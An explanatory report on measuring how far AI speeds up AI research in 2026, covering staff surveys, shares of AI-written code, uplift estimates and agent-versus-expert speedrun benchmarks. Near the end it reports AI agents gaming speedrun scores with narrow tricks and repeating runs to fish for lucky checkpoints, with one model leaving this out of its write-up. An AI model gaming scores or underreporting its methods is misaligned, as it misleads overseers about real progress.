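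Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that the number "lines up surprisingly well" with a rough estimate of how much faster researchers must work for the pace of AI progress to have doubled. Cotra does call the self-reports informal. But the estimate of about 10 is for researchers who do everything ten times faster, including thinking, reading and speaking, and staff probably didn't have this in mind when they clicked on an emoji.

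Taken literally, a 12-fold gain on someone's old work means finishing a former 40-hour week in 3 hours and 20 minutes, including the meetings and the time spent deciding what to do. It is much more plausible that particular steps are twelve times faster than that many people's whole jobs are. One employee quoted by Anthropic said around May 2026 that people have ideas and models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. That estimate leaves out the time people need to come up with the ideas.

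A few extreme answers could also have raised the average. If nine people say 5 and one says 75, the mean is 12, more than double what almost everyone reported. The gap was smaller in the Opus 4.5 survey, but the mean was still more than one and a half times the median.

| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | Productivity | 1.5 |
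| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Productivity with Opus 4.5 | Median 2 |
| March 2026 | 130 research staff | Output on projects they would have done anyway | Median about 4 |
| October 2026 | Staff voting by emoji | Speed at their own work | Average about 12 |

The figures rise eightfold in fourteen months, but the table is poor evidence of how quickly the benefit grew. Anthropic's models certainly improved over this period, and some of the rise is probably real. But the respondents, the question and probably the kind of average also changed, and the data don't let us separate the effects of these changes from the effect of better models.

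### Asking whether AI could replace a junior researcher

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI R&D. Most of the company's automated tests could no longer show this because the model scored near the top of them, so Anthropic relied on asking 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. This question is a better guide to how near full automation is than a question about speed, because it is about what AI can do alone.

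METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the answers provided little evidence about the risk. It considered 16 people a small sample, but objected more to the answer options, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would both have chosen that option, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the risk could still have been considerable.

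METR also thought the framing could have encouraged reassuring answers. At the start of the survey, Anthropic told employees that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model reached ASL-4, a higher tier in the company's safety policy. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five of the 16 employees initially chose an answer other than the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had changed their minds on reflection. It did not contact people whose answers implied low risk, some of whom might also have misread the question. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

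One of the five never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic's report said that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that this counted a missing answer as a "no". It expected Anthropic to correct the statement, and wrote a second version of its review that assumed the correction. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either version, but it vetoed neither and removed nothing from them.

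METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but mainly for reasons unrelated to the survey. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the job, and in the months since the model's release nobody had credibly reported that it had automated a whole field of research. For future surveys, METR recommended using neutral wording, recruiting more respondents, and either adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

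Even a well-designed survey of this kind would quickly go out of date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August report, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models Anthropic had by July 15 might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The two kinds of survey may also err in opposite directions. Staff who are enthusiastic about their company's product might overstate how much it helps them, yet understate its abilities when they know that a high estimate could trigger stricter safety requirements. Nobody has measured either effect at Anthropic, but the possibility makes it unwise to correct every self-report downward by the same amount.

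### What self-reports can still show

Changes over time are more informative than any single figure, as long as the question's wording stays the same. If people always reported 1.5 times their true speedup, reports of 1.3 one year and 2 the next would correspond to true values of about 0.87 and 1.33. The reported growth of about 54% would still be correct.

In a survey in early 2026, METR asked people to recall their value uplift in March 2025, estimate it for March 2026 and forecast it for March 2027, using the same wording for each date. The medians were 1.3, 2 and 2.5. Because all three answers came from the same survey, they show only how people thought at that time that AI's help was changing. METR would like to survey the same people again to see whether their 2027 estimates match their forecasts.

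Self-reports could also become less accurate over time, just as the true gains become large, because people who use AI every day gradually lose their sense of how long work takes without it. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. To estimate how long a task would take by hand, someone like that has to remember a way of working they have given up, and the tools they would need may have changed too.

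Still, the surveys are some evidence that AI now helps a lot. Anthropic's staff would have to be wrong by a factor of 4 for their reported fourfold gain to be no gain, whereas the developers in the 2025 trial were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Errors that large are possible, but a real and sizable gain seems more likely, and Kwa's calculation from the company's code output also puts researcher uplift there above 2. The surveys don't show whether the true figure in March 2026 was closer to 1.5 or to 3, a difference that would matter a great deal for a forecast.

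People's choices could help check what they say. METR asked respondents how much of their salary they would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median answer was 29%. This suggests that they value AI highly, but METR considers the evidence weak because Claude estimated the salaries, some people offered more than their entire pay, and employers get most of the benefit when employees produce more. METR suggests asking employers instead, and actually taking AI away for a month from some of the people who name a price, so that everyone has a reason to answer carefully.

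METR also recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or productivity researchers, who have more practice judging what a tool is worth to a team. A manager's estimate might be less biased because it doesn't depend on how fast the manager feels they are working.

All the company surveys on METR's list of earlier work come from Anthropic, so they don't show whether its staff are typical of researchers at leading companies or far ahead of them. METR would like to see staff at several companies asked the same questions, which would at least show whether differences in their answers come from the people or from the wording.

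## What does the share of code written by AI show?

Unlike surveys, counts of AI-written code don't depend on people remembering how long their work used to take. They also cover more companies, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all said how much of their code AI writes. The shares have risen quickly to 75% and more, and can easily be mistaken for the share of the companies' work that AI now does.

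### What the companies count

AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, according to *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024). The share reached 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (Semafor, 2026).

What Google counts as AI-generated code may have changed over time. On a podcast in June 2025, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of code that used AI-generated suggestions. In February 2026, Computer Weekly quoted the finance chief of Google's parent company, Alphabet, as saying that coding agents wrote about half of the code and engineers then reviewed it. *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the 75% as new code that AI generated and engineers approved. A tool that finishes a line and an agent that writes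 a whole file both produce AI-generated code, but they give very different amounts of help.

OpenAI's figure is the least precise. Its president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference in spring 2026 that AI wrote roughly 80% of the company's code, but added that it was hard to know what share AI was not writing. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) notes that the evidence on productivity is much more contested than such numbers suggest.

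Anthropic reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before it released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025. The company's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure counts only merged code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. This tracing misses some of Claude's code, and some of the remaining lines come from programs that generate code automatically, so people probably typed less than 20% of the merged code.

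Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The introduction to the same essay gives the same multiple relative to 2021–2025. The two figures can't both be exactly right, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, but the inconsistency matters little. According to Kwa's account of the company's data, output in the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5 times the 2024 level. Even if it had been that high all year, the 2021–2025 average would be only 1.3 times the 2024 level, and 8 times the 2024 level would still be about 6 times that average.

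The company itself calls the 8 "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality.

### Why a share of code is not a share of work

Suppose Ines and Tomas each wrote 100 lines of code a day before AI. Ines still writes 100, and AI now writes 400 more for her. Tomas now writes only 20, and AI writes the other 80. AI's share is 80% for both of them, but Ines produces five times as much code as before, while Tomas produces the same amount.

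The share also becomes less informative as it approaches 100%. If AI starts writing 900 lines a day for Ines instead of 400, her total doubles from 500 lines to 1,000, but AI's share only rises from 80% to 90%. In October 2026 Pichai said that the percentage had lost relevance and that Google now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*).

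Writing code is also only part of the job. Ines might spend an hour working out what a script should do, wait five minutes while AI writes it, and spend another 40 minutes checking it. AI would have written all of the code, even though Ines's own work took up nearly all of the time.

At Anthropic, the growing volume of code has made human review a new bottleneck. Another copy of Claude now checks every proposed change before it can be merged. The company tested this reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. This is useful because experienced engineers had missed those bugs.

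People also step in while agents are working. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully. In more than half of them, someone intervened at least once.

Anthropic's 80% figure for May 2026 is the share of code written by AI, not the share of AI research that was automated. Even in August, by the company's own figure, AI did 26% of the work with only high-level supervision.

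### How much AI OpenAI's researchers use

OpenAI has published more about how much its staff use AI than about how much code this produces. *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its July announcement of a new model, reports that the share of the company's research compute used for coding inference, which means running trained models on coding tasks, grew 100-fold over six months.

A share cannot exceed 100%, so this one must have started at 1% or less. It could have grown from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect the company's other uses of its chips, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would transform them. The growth figure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

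Over the same period, the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) used by the company's agents grew only about 22-fold. If both figures cover the same activity and total research compute did not shrink, each token took at least 4.5 times as much compute as before, which larger models could explain. But the two figures may cover different groups of staff or different kinds of use.

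Other counts show the same rapid growth. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that median use among the company's researchers was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, compared with 27 times higher among its engineers. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Agents in the research organization ran for a combined 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor, a ratio that had been below 1 before June.

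These numbers measure the inputs to research, so an agent that runs all night and produces nothing useful adds as much to the total as one that finds an important bug. OpenAI warns that such figures "do not measure research progress on their own".

The share of compute that goes to coding agents could still be more informative than a count of code if OpenAI published the actual figure. Chips that run coding agents can't run experiments at the same time, so a company that gave agents a large share of its chips would show that it values their work at least as much as the experiments it gave up. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of AI companies' R&D spending goes to inference, and ask companies to publish it.

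OpenAI has also counted experiments, which are closer to research than code is. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the data began in January 2025. Use of coding agents rose over the same period, but so did the company's supply of chips, and more chips would allow more experiments even without better tools.

### From eight times the code to research output

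In July 2026, Kwa used Anthropic's 8-fold rise in code to estimate researcher uplift at the company. The calculation uses a Cobb-Douglas function, which is the economist's usual starting point for describing how two inputs produce one output. The square-root rule from Ines's first example is a special case. In general:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of working time spent on code before AI. The function has diminishing returns, so additional code helps less and less unless the other work grows too.

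Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median answer from people asked what seemed reasonable. If researchers divide their time to maximize research output, this function implies that they still spend half of it on code. The amount of other work then stays the same while the amount of code grows 8-fold, so research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

The result depends quite strongly on β, and Kwa is very uncertain about its value. If code took up 30% of researchers' time, 8 times the code would mean 1.9 times the research. If it took up 60%, it would mean 3.5 times the research. The uplift would be below 2 if code took up less than a third of their time.

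A Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that code can replace other work to a moderate degree. Substitution may be harder than that, if extra code is nearly useless without more ideas to test, or easier, if a researcher can make up for fewer ideas by testing many more variations. Kwa tried both possibilities with a more general function that lets the ease of substitution vary. The table applies this function to Ines, who spent 20 hours of her 40-hour week on code before AI. In every row, she now produces 8 times as much code.

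| Can code replace other work? | Coding speed per hour | Hours on code | Hours on other work | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23 times | 7 | 33 | 2.7 times |
| Moderately (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 20 | 20 | 2.8 times |
| Easily | 4.8 times | 33 | 7 | 2.9 times |

(The elasticities of substitution are 0.5, 1 and 2.)

Research output is nearly the same whether code is a poor or a good replacement for other work, because the 8-fold rise in code already reflects how Ines chose to spend her time. If code is a poor replacement, she soon has enough of it and moves most of her hours elsewhere. To still produce 8 times as much code, she would need AI to make her enormously faster at it, which would also leave her a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, she moves her hours into coding, so a much smaller gain in speed explains the same rise. But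 she would only do that if the extra code was worth a lot.

The observed rise also rules out the most extreme possibility, that every unit of other work needs a fixed amount of code and any extra code is useless. In that case, Ines could at most double both her code and her other work, even if coding took no time, so she would have no reason to write 8 times as much code.

For the same reason, Kwa prefers measuring how much code people write to measuring how fast they write it. If we knew only that Ines coded 8 times as fast per hour, her research output could have grown anywhere from 2.2 to 4.5 times under the same range of assumptions. But the close agreement in the table is partly luck, because the effects cancel best when code has grown about sevenfold.

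### Longer code and less useful code

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, which is doubtful because AI often writes more lines than a person would to do the same thing. Kwa checked this in data from METR's early-2025 trial, using the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI. Their finished changes added about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), an estimate Kwa calls sketchy. Dividing the 8-fold rise in code by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise, and the square root of that is about 2.1.

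That trial is a weak guide to Anthropic in 2026. Kwa argues from timing that longer code can't explain most of the rise in output. Output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code when output was at 2.5 times, and the newer models don't seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. If the rise to 2.5 times was all padding and none of the later rise was, code still grew 3.2-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.8. This argument would fail if people had since stopped reading the code closely, because then nobody would be cutting the padding.

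Some of the new code may also do things that hardly matter, like the website Ines built for her results. Across the software industry, the amount of code can grow much faster than its value. Developers on GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, saved about one billion changes in 2025. By mid-2026 they were saving 275 million a week, on pace for about 14 billion over the year, according to Anthropic. It's very hard to believe that programmers were getting 14 times as much done.

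Kwa's function already allows for some of this, since it treats each extra piece of code as worth less than the last. A further correction is needed only if there is more low-value code than the function predicts. Kwa also gives a minimum value for such code. If AI makes Ines at most 25 times as fast at a task, and she chooses to spend an hour on it instead of her usual work, the result must be worth at least an hour of that work. The task would have taken her up to 25 hours by hand, so each of those hours is worth at least 4% of a normal one. This minimum is so low that a lot of the code could still be nearly useless.

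Anthropic's count also includes code for the software it sells, as well as code for training models. Code that makes Claude Code more pleasant to use might be very valuable to the company without improving its next model. Kwa acknowledges that if the gains are mostly in jobs outside research, the research itself has sped up less.

AI may also help least with the code that matters most. Suppose half of Ines's coding hours went to simple plotting scripts and half to the code that trains models. AI makes her 13.6 times as fast at the scripts but only 2.4 times as fast at the training code. She still produces 8 times as much code in total, but if the two kinds combine by the same square-root rule, her code is only 5.7 times as valuable and her research output is 2.4 times as high. Kwa uses a model of this type that also accounts for code being 1.83 times as long, and finds an uplift close to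 2.

### Coding because it is fun

Kwa estimates the value of code from the time people spend on it. This works only if people choose sensibly how to spend their time, but they may also code more because AI has made it fun, as the browser maintainer in METR's trial found.

Suppose Ines enjoys working with agents so much that she now spends 30 hours a week on code and only 10 on everything else. If AI makes her 5.3 times as fast at code, she produces about 160 units of it, 8 times the 20 she produced before. Kwa's formula would put her research output at 2.8 times its old level. But her other work has halved from 20 units to 10, so by the square-root rule her true gain is √(160 × 10) ÷ 20, which is 2. If she had kept her old schedule, her gain would have been 2.3.

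Kwa expects this error to grow as AI gets better at coding, while the error from longer code should stay fairly constant. Records of how Anthropic's staff divide their time would help show how well code substitutes for other work, but someone would also have to judge whether the extra hours on code were worthwhile.

Changes in who writes code could also distort the count. Anthropic divides its total by the number of people who have contributed code in the past twelve months, so the average falls if salespeople start writing the occasional script and rises if occasional contributors stop. Kwa doubts that this explains much of the increase.

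### Is researcher uplift at Anthropic above 2?

Kwa's best estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, with the true figure probably above 2. Nate Rush of METR, who worked on its developer trials, finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single measure. Rush suggests that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long as a person's, and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code, in which case, Rush says, the argument for an uplift above 2 "falls apart". Rush also worries more than Kwa about which people the count includes.

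| What the 8-fold rise contains | Real growth in code | Research output |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| Code 1.22 times as long | 6.6 times | 2.6 times |
| Code 1.83 times as long | 4.4 times | 2.1 times |
| Code 2.57 times as long | 3.1 times | 1.8 times |
| Rush's example | 2.5 times | 1.6 times |

Kwa still expects more than 2, mainly because the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than code. The figure would be below 2 only if the problems with the count were large and AI also helped little with the rest of researchers' work.

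AI probably speeds up the non-coding work by more than a little. At OpenAI, researchers' use of agents grew between January and August 2026 in every category of research work, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen at the office hours several teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents produced, so AI does not help equally with every part of the job. But if AI made the non-coding half of the work even 1.5 times as fast, Rush's 2.5-fold growth in code would correspond to an uplift of 1.9.

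An uplift of around 2 therefore seems a reasonable reading of Anthropic's figures, although 1.5 and 3 are both quite possible. Kwa's 2.5 looks slightly high for an estimate based only on a count of code. Adjusting for code that is longer and weighted more towards easy tasks is enough to lower it to about 2, before any allowance for products or pointless scripts.

Part of the disagreement would be easy to settle. Anthropic could take samples of code written by people and by Claude, and have a model delete as many lines as it can without changing what the code does. If Claude's samples shrank much more than the human ones, Anthropic would know roughly how much of the 8 was padding. It would be harder to find out how much of the remaining code mattered. To help with that, Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to publish the share of their technical advances that AI produced.

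## How do AI agents compare with experts on well-specified research tasks?

A research task with a fixed goal and scoring rule can show whether code achieved anything, which counts of code can't. Experts and AI agents working alone can attempt the same task, and their scores can be compared.

### People used to win by taking longer

In November 2024, METR published RE-Bench, one of the first careful comparisons of AI agents with human experts. It has seven small machine learning research tasks, each with a numerical score and a working but unimpressive starting solution. One task is to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its output. Another is to predict from small experiments which settings would suit a larger training run. METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts, and gave the same tasks to agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview.

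Whether agents or experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored about twice as high as the agents.

The agents led early partly because people start slowly. An expert has to read the code before changing it, whereas the agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as a person. But extra time helped the agents much less than it helped the experts. In PaperBench, a 2025 test in which agents rebuild the results of published papers, people also trailed the agents at first and later overtook them.

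The crossing point matters because most research projects take much longer than a day. An agent that outperforms experts for two hours and then stops improving can save Ines an afternoon of work, but it can't take over her project. By 2026, agents could keep improving their results for much longer, and on at least one task they had far surpassed what a person achieves in a working day.

### From 3 times to 52 times

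That task is a test Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. According to Anthropic, a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

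The human figure of 4 times is how far someone gets in a working day, not the best they could do, so Mythos Preview's 52 times doesn't make it 13 times as good as a person. Speedups multiply, so it makes more sense to count doublings. A speedup of 4 times takes two doublings, and 52 times takes about 5.7. If every doubling took a person the same two to four hours, they would need roughly 11 to 23 hours to match Mythos Preview. The true time is probably longer, since people tend to find the easy improvements first.

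Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speedup. The test is also tiny. Prime Intellect, an AI company that has run larger tests of this kind, points out that it runs on ordinary processors. The comparison between models is more reliable than the multiple itself, because each model gets the same task.

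### A contest that people have already worked on for two years

Improvements are much harder to find in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2. All contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach the same accuracy at predicting text, but they may change the model's design, the training method and the code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 38 contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

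Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, began as an entry in the speedrun and is now widely used outside it.

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to try out a measure it calls the expenditure horizon. Suppose Ines's employer wants a program to run faster and can spend money on either Ines or an agent. The agent finds a few improvements quickly and cheaply, then fewer and fewer. Ines is slower at first but keeps finding them at a steady rate. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which both would achieve the same improvement, and above which Ines would achieve more.

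### What people charge for 1%

To calculate the horizon, METR needed to estimate how long people take to achieve a given speedup. It asked two of the most prolific contestants how long six of their records had taken. They reported about 140 hours in total for a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%.

METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate how long each record took, using the code and the related discussion. These estimates were too low for the six records with known times, so METR raised all the estimates by 58%. That gave about 16 hours per 1% for the records since January 2025. At $150 an hour, this comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

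This estimate is very uncertain. The correction of 58% could plausibly have been anything from 7% to 162%, and Claude's guesses matched the contestants' reports poorly. For one record that had taken 40 hours, Claude guessed about 7.

The interviews also left out a lot of thinking time. One contestant had spent roughly 500 hours over the year thinking about ideas and discussing them. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contestants reported for the six records. Including this time would roughly double the price. The price also excludes computing, but this matters little because each contestant spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on it for all their records.

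### Agents are cheaper for the first few thousand dollars

METR then had six models try to beat a record from March 2026. Each worked alone for up to five days, with 32 H100 chips and about $10,000 to spend on chips and model use.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no real speedup. Their scores rose during the runs, but the gains turned out to be noise when METR timed their final programs again. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster with $10,000. At METR's estimated price, people would have made it about 4% faster for the same amount.

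A budget of $3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work at $150 an hour, whereas the experts in RE-Bench had overtaken the agents within eight. The two contests are too different for an exact comparison, but this suggests that the crossing point had moved later by mid-2026. The size of the move depends heavily on what human progress costs:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
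|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The 500 hours of thinking suggest that METR underestimated the human effort. If it did, agents are more competitive than the middle row implies. The agents' runs may also have cost more than necessary. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, because the agents had constant access to all 32 chips and probably used them wastefully. METR expects a better setup would lower the cost, but doubts it would change the horizon dramatically or let the agents find much larger speedups.

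METR compares the problem to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low apples picks them quickly, but sending it back to the same tree doesn't help because they are gone. Similarly, a company can't get a thousand times the improvement by running a cheap agent a thousand times.

The contest's maintainer reviewed the two best models' ideas and would have accepted about 70% of them. These accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, so the gains from acceptable ideas were about 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 had tried about 650 variants, largely different combinations of the same few settings. But it also found slow steps in its logs and overhauled how training data reaches the chips, a change the maintainer called the "coolest one" of the batch.

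The expenditure horizon only covers agents working alone. Ines and an agent together might do better than either of them for the same money, and METR tested people working with AI in its November pilot on the fine-tuning script. The horizon is also undefined if people never overtake the agent at any budget. If that became true across all of AI R&D, not just in one contest, many companies would say that AI research had been automated.

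### Newer models keep going for days

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) tested agents on a different track of the speedrun, where the aim is to reach the target in the fewest training steps. Contestants may change the optimizer (the method that updates the model's weights) and a few other settings. Agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 carried out about 10,000 training runs over two weeks. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus reached 2,930.

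That is an improvement of 2%, and the two agents together used about 14,000 hours of chip time. Even at an assumed $1 an hour, the chips would have cost $14,000. If METR's price also applies to this track, which nobody has checked, people would have charged about $5,000 for the same improvement. So an agent can set a record without being cheaper than a person, although Prime Intellect used chips that would otherwise have been idle.

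A larger comparison followed in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, with 153 runs by 18 models on eight H200 chips each. OpenAI, by contrast, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the main speedrun with a single H100 for less than a day. The table gives some of Prime Intellect's results.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% |
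| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% |

(The percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600.)

Fable 5 was only slightly ahead of Opus 5 after a day, but its best run lasted more than eight days, and about half of its improvement came after the first day. This is a large change from RE-Bench, where agents gained little from extra hours, though Fable 5 still fell short of the best human result. The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, because it uses each model's best run out of several, and Opus 5's lasted only about three days.

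Newer models may also be finding better ideas. In a similar contest to train an image classifier, Fable introduced progressive resizing, which usually means starting the training on small images and moving to larger ones. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made mostly marginal changes to existing solutions, according to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. ("Sota" means state of the art, and specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a scoring rule while defeating its purpose.)

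### METR's tests before release

Anthropic has given METR access to several of its 2026 models before releasing them. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. The tasks were no longer hard enough to show the limit of its abilities. But Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it focused on the wrong measures of success. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

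By September, METR was using the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a more constrained version of the contest. METR (2026) ran a few tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, including this speedrun, mainly to complement what Anthropic had told it, which included scores on 212 benchmarks. The speedrun was also one of five tasks in the evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, in which METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. A speedrun can help answer the first question, but it provides very little evidence about what had already happened inside the company.

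METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, those with easily checked results, based on its performance on the budget speedrun and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI R&D. It formed this view by September 23, before its October assessment of Anthropic, which drew on much more internal evidence.

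METR itself drafted the summaries for the September models and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could then review and edit them before METR approved the final versions. This gave Anthropic some influence over the wording, so the summaries are less independent than a report METR publishes alone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, similarly describes the model as "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". Five months earlier, the older Mythos Preview had already done far better on the training-speed test than a skilled researcher does in a working day. Both can be true because making a given program faster is a small part of a researcher's job.

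METR's update of November 20 covers public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The test of Mythos 5 shows one reason. Once a model solves most of the hard tasks, evaluators need harder ones, and experts have to spend a lot of time building them and finding out how long people take to do them.

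### Why these tasks suit agents

An attempt at the speedrun takes about a minute and a half and produces a clear number. Running each of GPT-5.5's 650 variants once would take about 15 hours on a single eight-chip machine. At a leading company, testing whether a new method improves the largest models may cost millions of dollars in training compute. Nobody can run 650 tests of that kind, so researchers have to decide which few methods are worth testing, a skill the speedrun hardly requires.

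Improvements to a small model may also fail to carry over to a large one. Prime Intellect is not confident that methods from this kind of speedrun would scale or that companies would use them in real training. The speedrun's maintainer thought most of the agents' changes would be less useful for other models than the more general changes people often contribute.

Another weakness of public contests is that their solutions are public. When METR started agents from an older record, it found that later solutions had leaked into the agents' training data. It therefore used the March 2026 record for its main results, and believes the models didn't know any later solutions.

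Memory can't explain all of the agents' success, though. On an unpublished machine learning task, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6, according to *METR*, a third-party summary of METR's test. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find, test and implement those insights. But Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

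Agents can also exploit a fixed score. In METR's speedrun tests, one model's program stopped training the first time it reached the target accuracy, and another's froze part of the network once it was within about 0.001 of the target. Both tricks shortened the measured time, but they were fitted so closely to this target that the maintainer would have rejected them. A company that relied on such results without checking them would overestimate its progress.

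Agents did much worse on a task that also had a fixed score but required a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a method for improving an already trained model. The target was the improvement achieved in a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that improvement, after adjustments for slower training and for gains that broke the task's rules. Fable 5 achieved none of it, although it came closest to the human record in Prime Intellect's comparison.

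Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would raise their score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeats out. The 15% comes from a single task based on a single paper, so it is a poor estimate of how agents would do on new ideas in general. Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training still failed to match its results, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem.

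## Can AI decide which experiments to run and what they show?

Someone has to choose what an agent should optimize and, when it finishes, work out whether the result means anything. This takes research judgment, which researchers often call "research taste". Anthropic says this includes deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, and that people still have the advantage here.

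Good judgment can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Suppose Ines has ten ideas for improving a model, only one of which works, and enough computing power to test two. If she picks at random, she has a 20% chance of finding the one that works. If she can rule out five of the bad ideas in advance, her chance doubles to 40%, the same as if she had picked at random with twice as many chips.

### A test that separates judgment from coding

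*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill separately from the ability to write code. Its eight tasks cover work such as selecting training data, fine-tuning models and making models harder to trick. The tasks are unpublished to keep solutions out of models' training data.

The tested model describes each experiment in words, and a coding agent writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the results. Every participant uses the same agent, which is built on Claude Opus 4.8. The tested model then interprets the report and designs the next experiment. It can continue until it has used 40 hours of chip time or five days have passed.

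In a sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn published but did not use, the aim is to pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A sensible first experiment takes an equal amount of text from each language and filters nothing out, which gives later experiments a baseline for measuring how much filtering helps.

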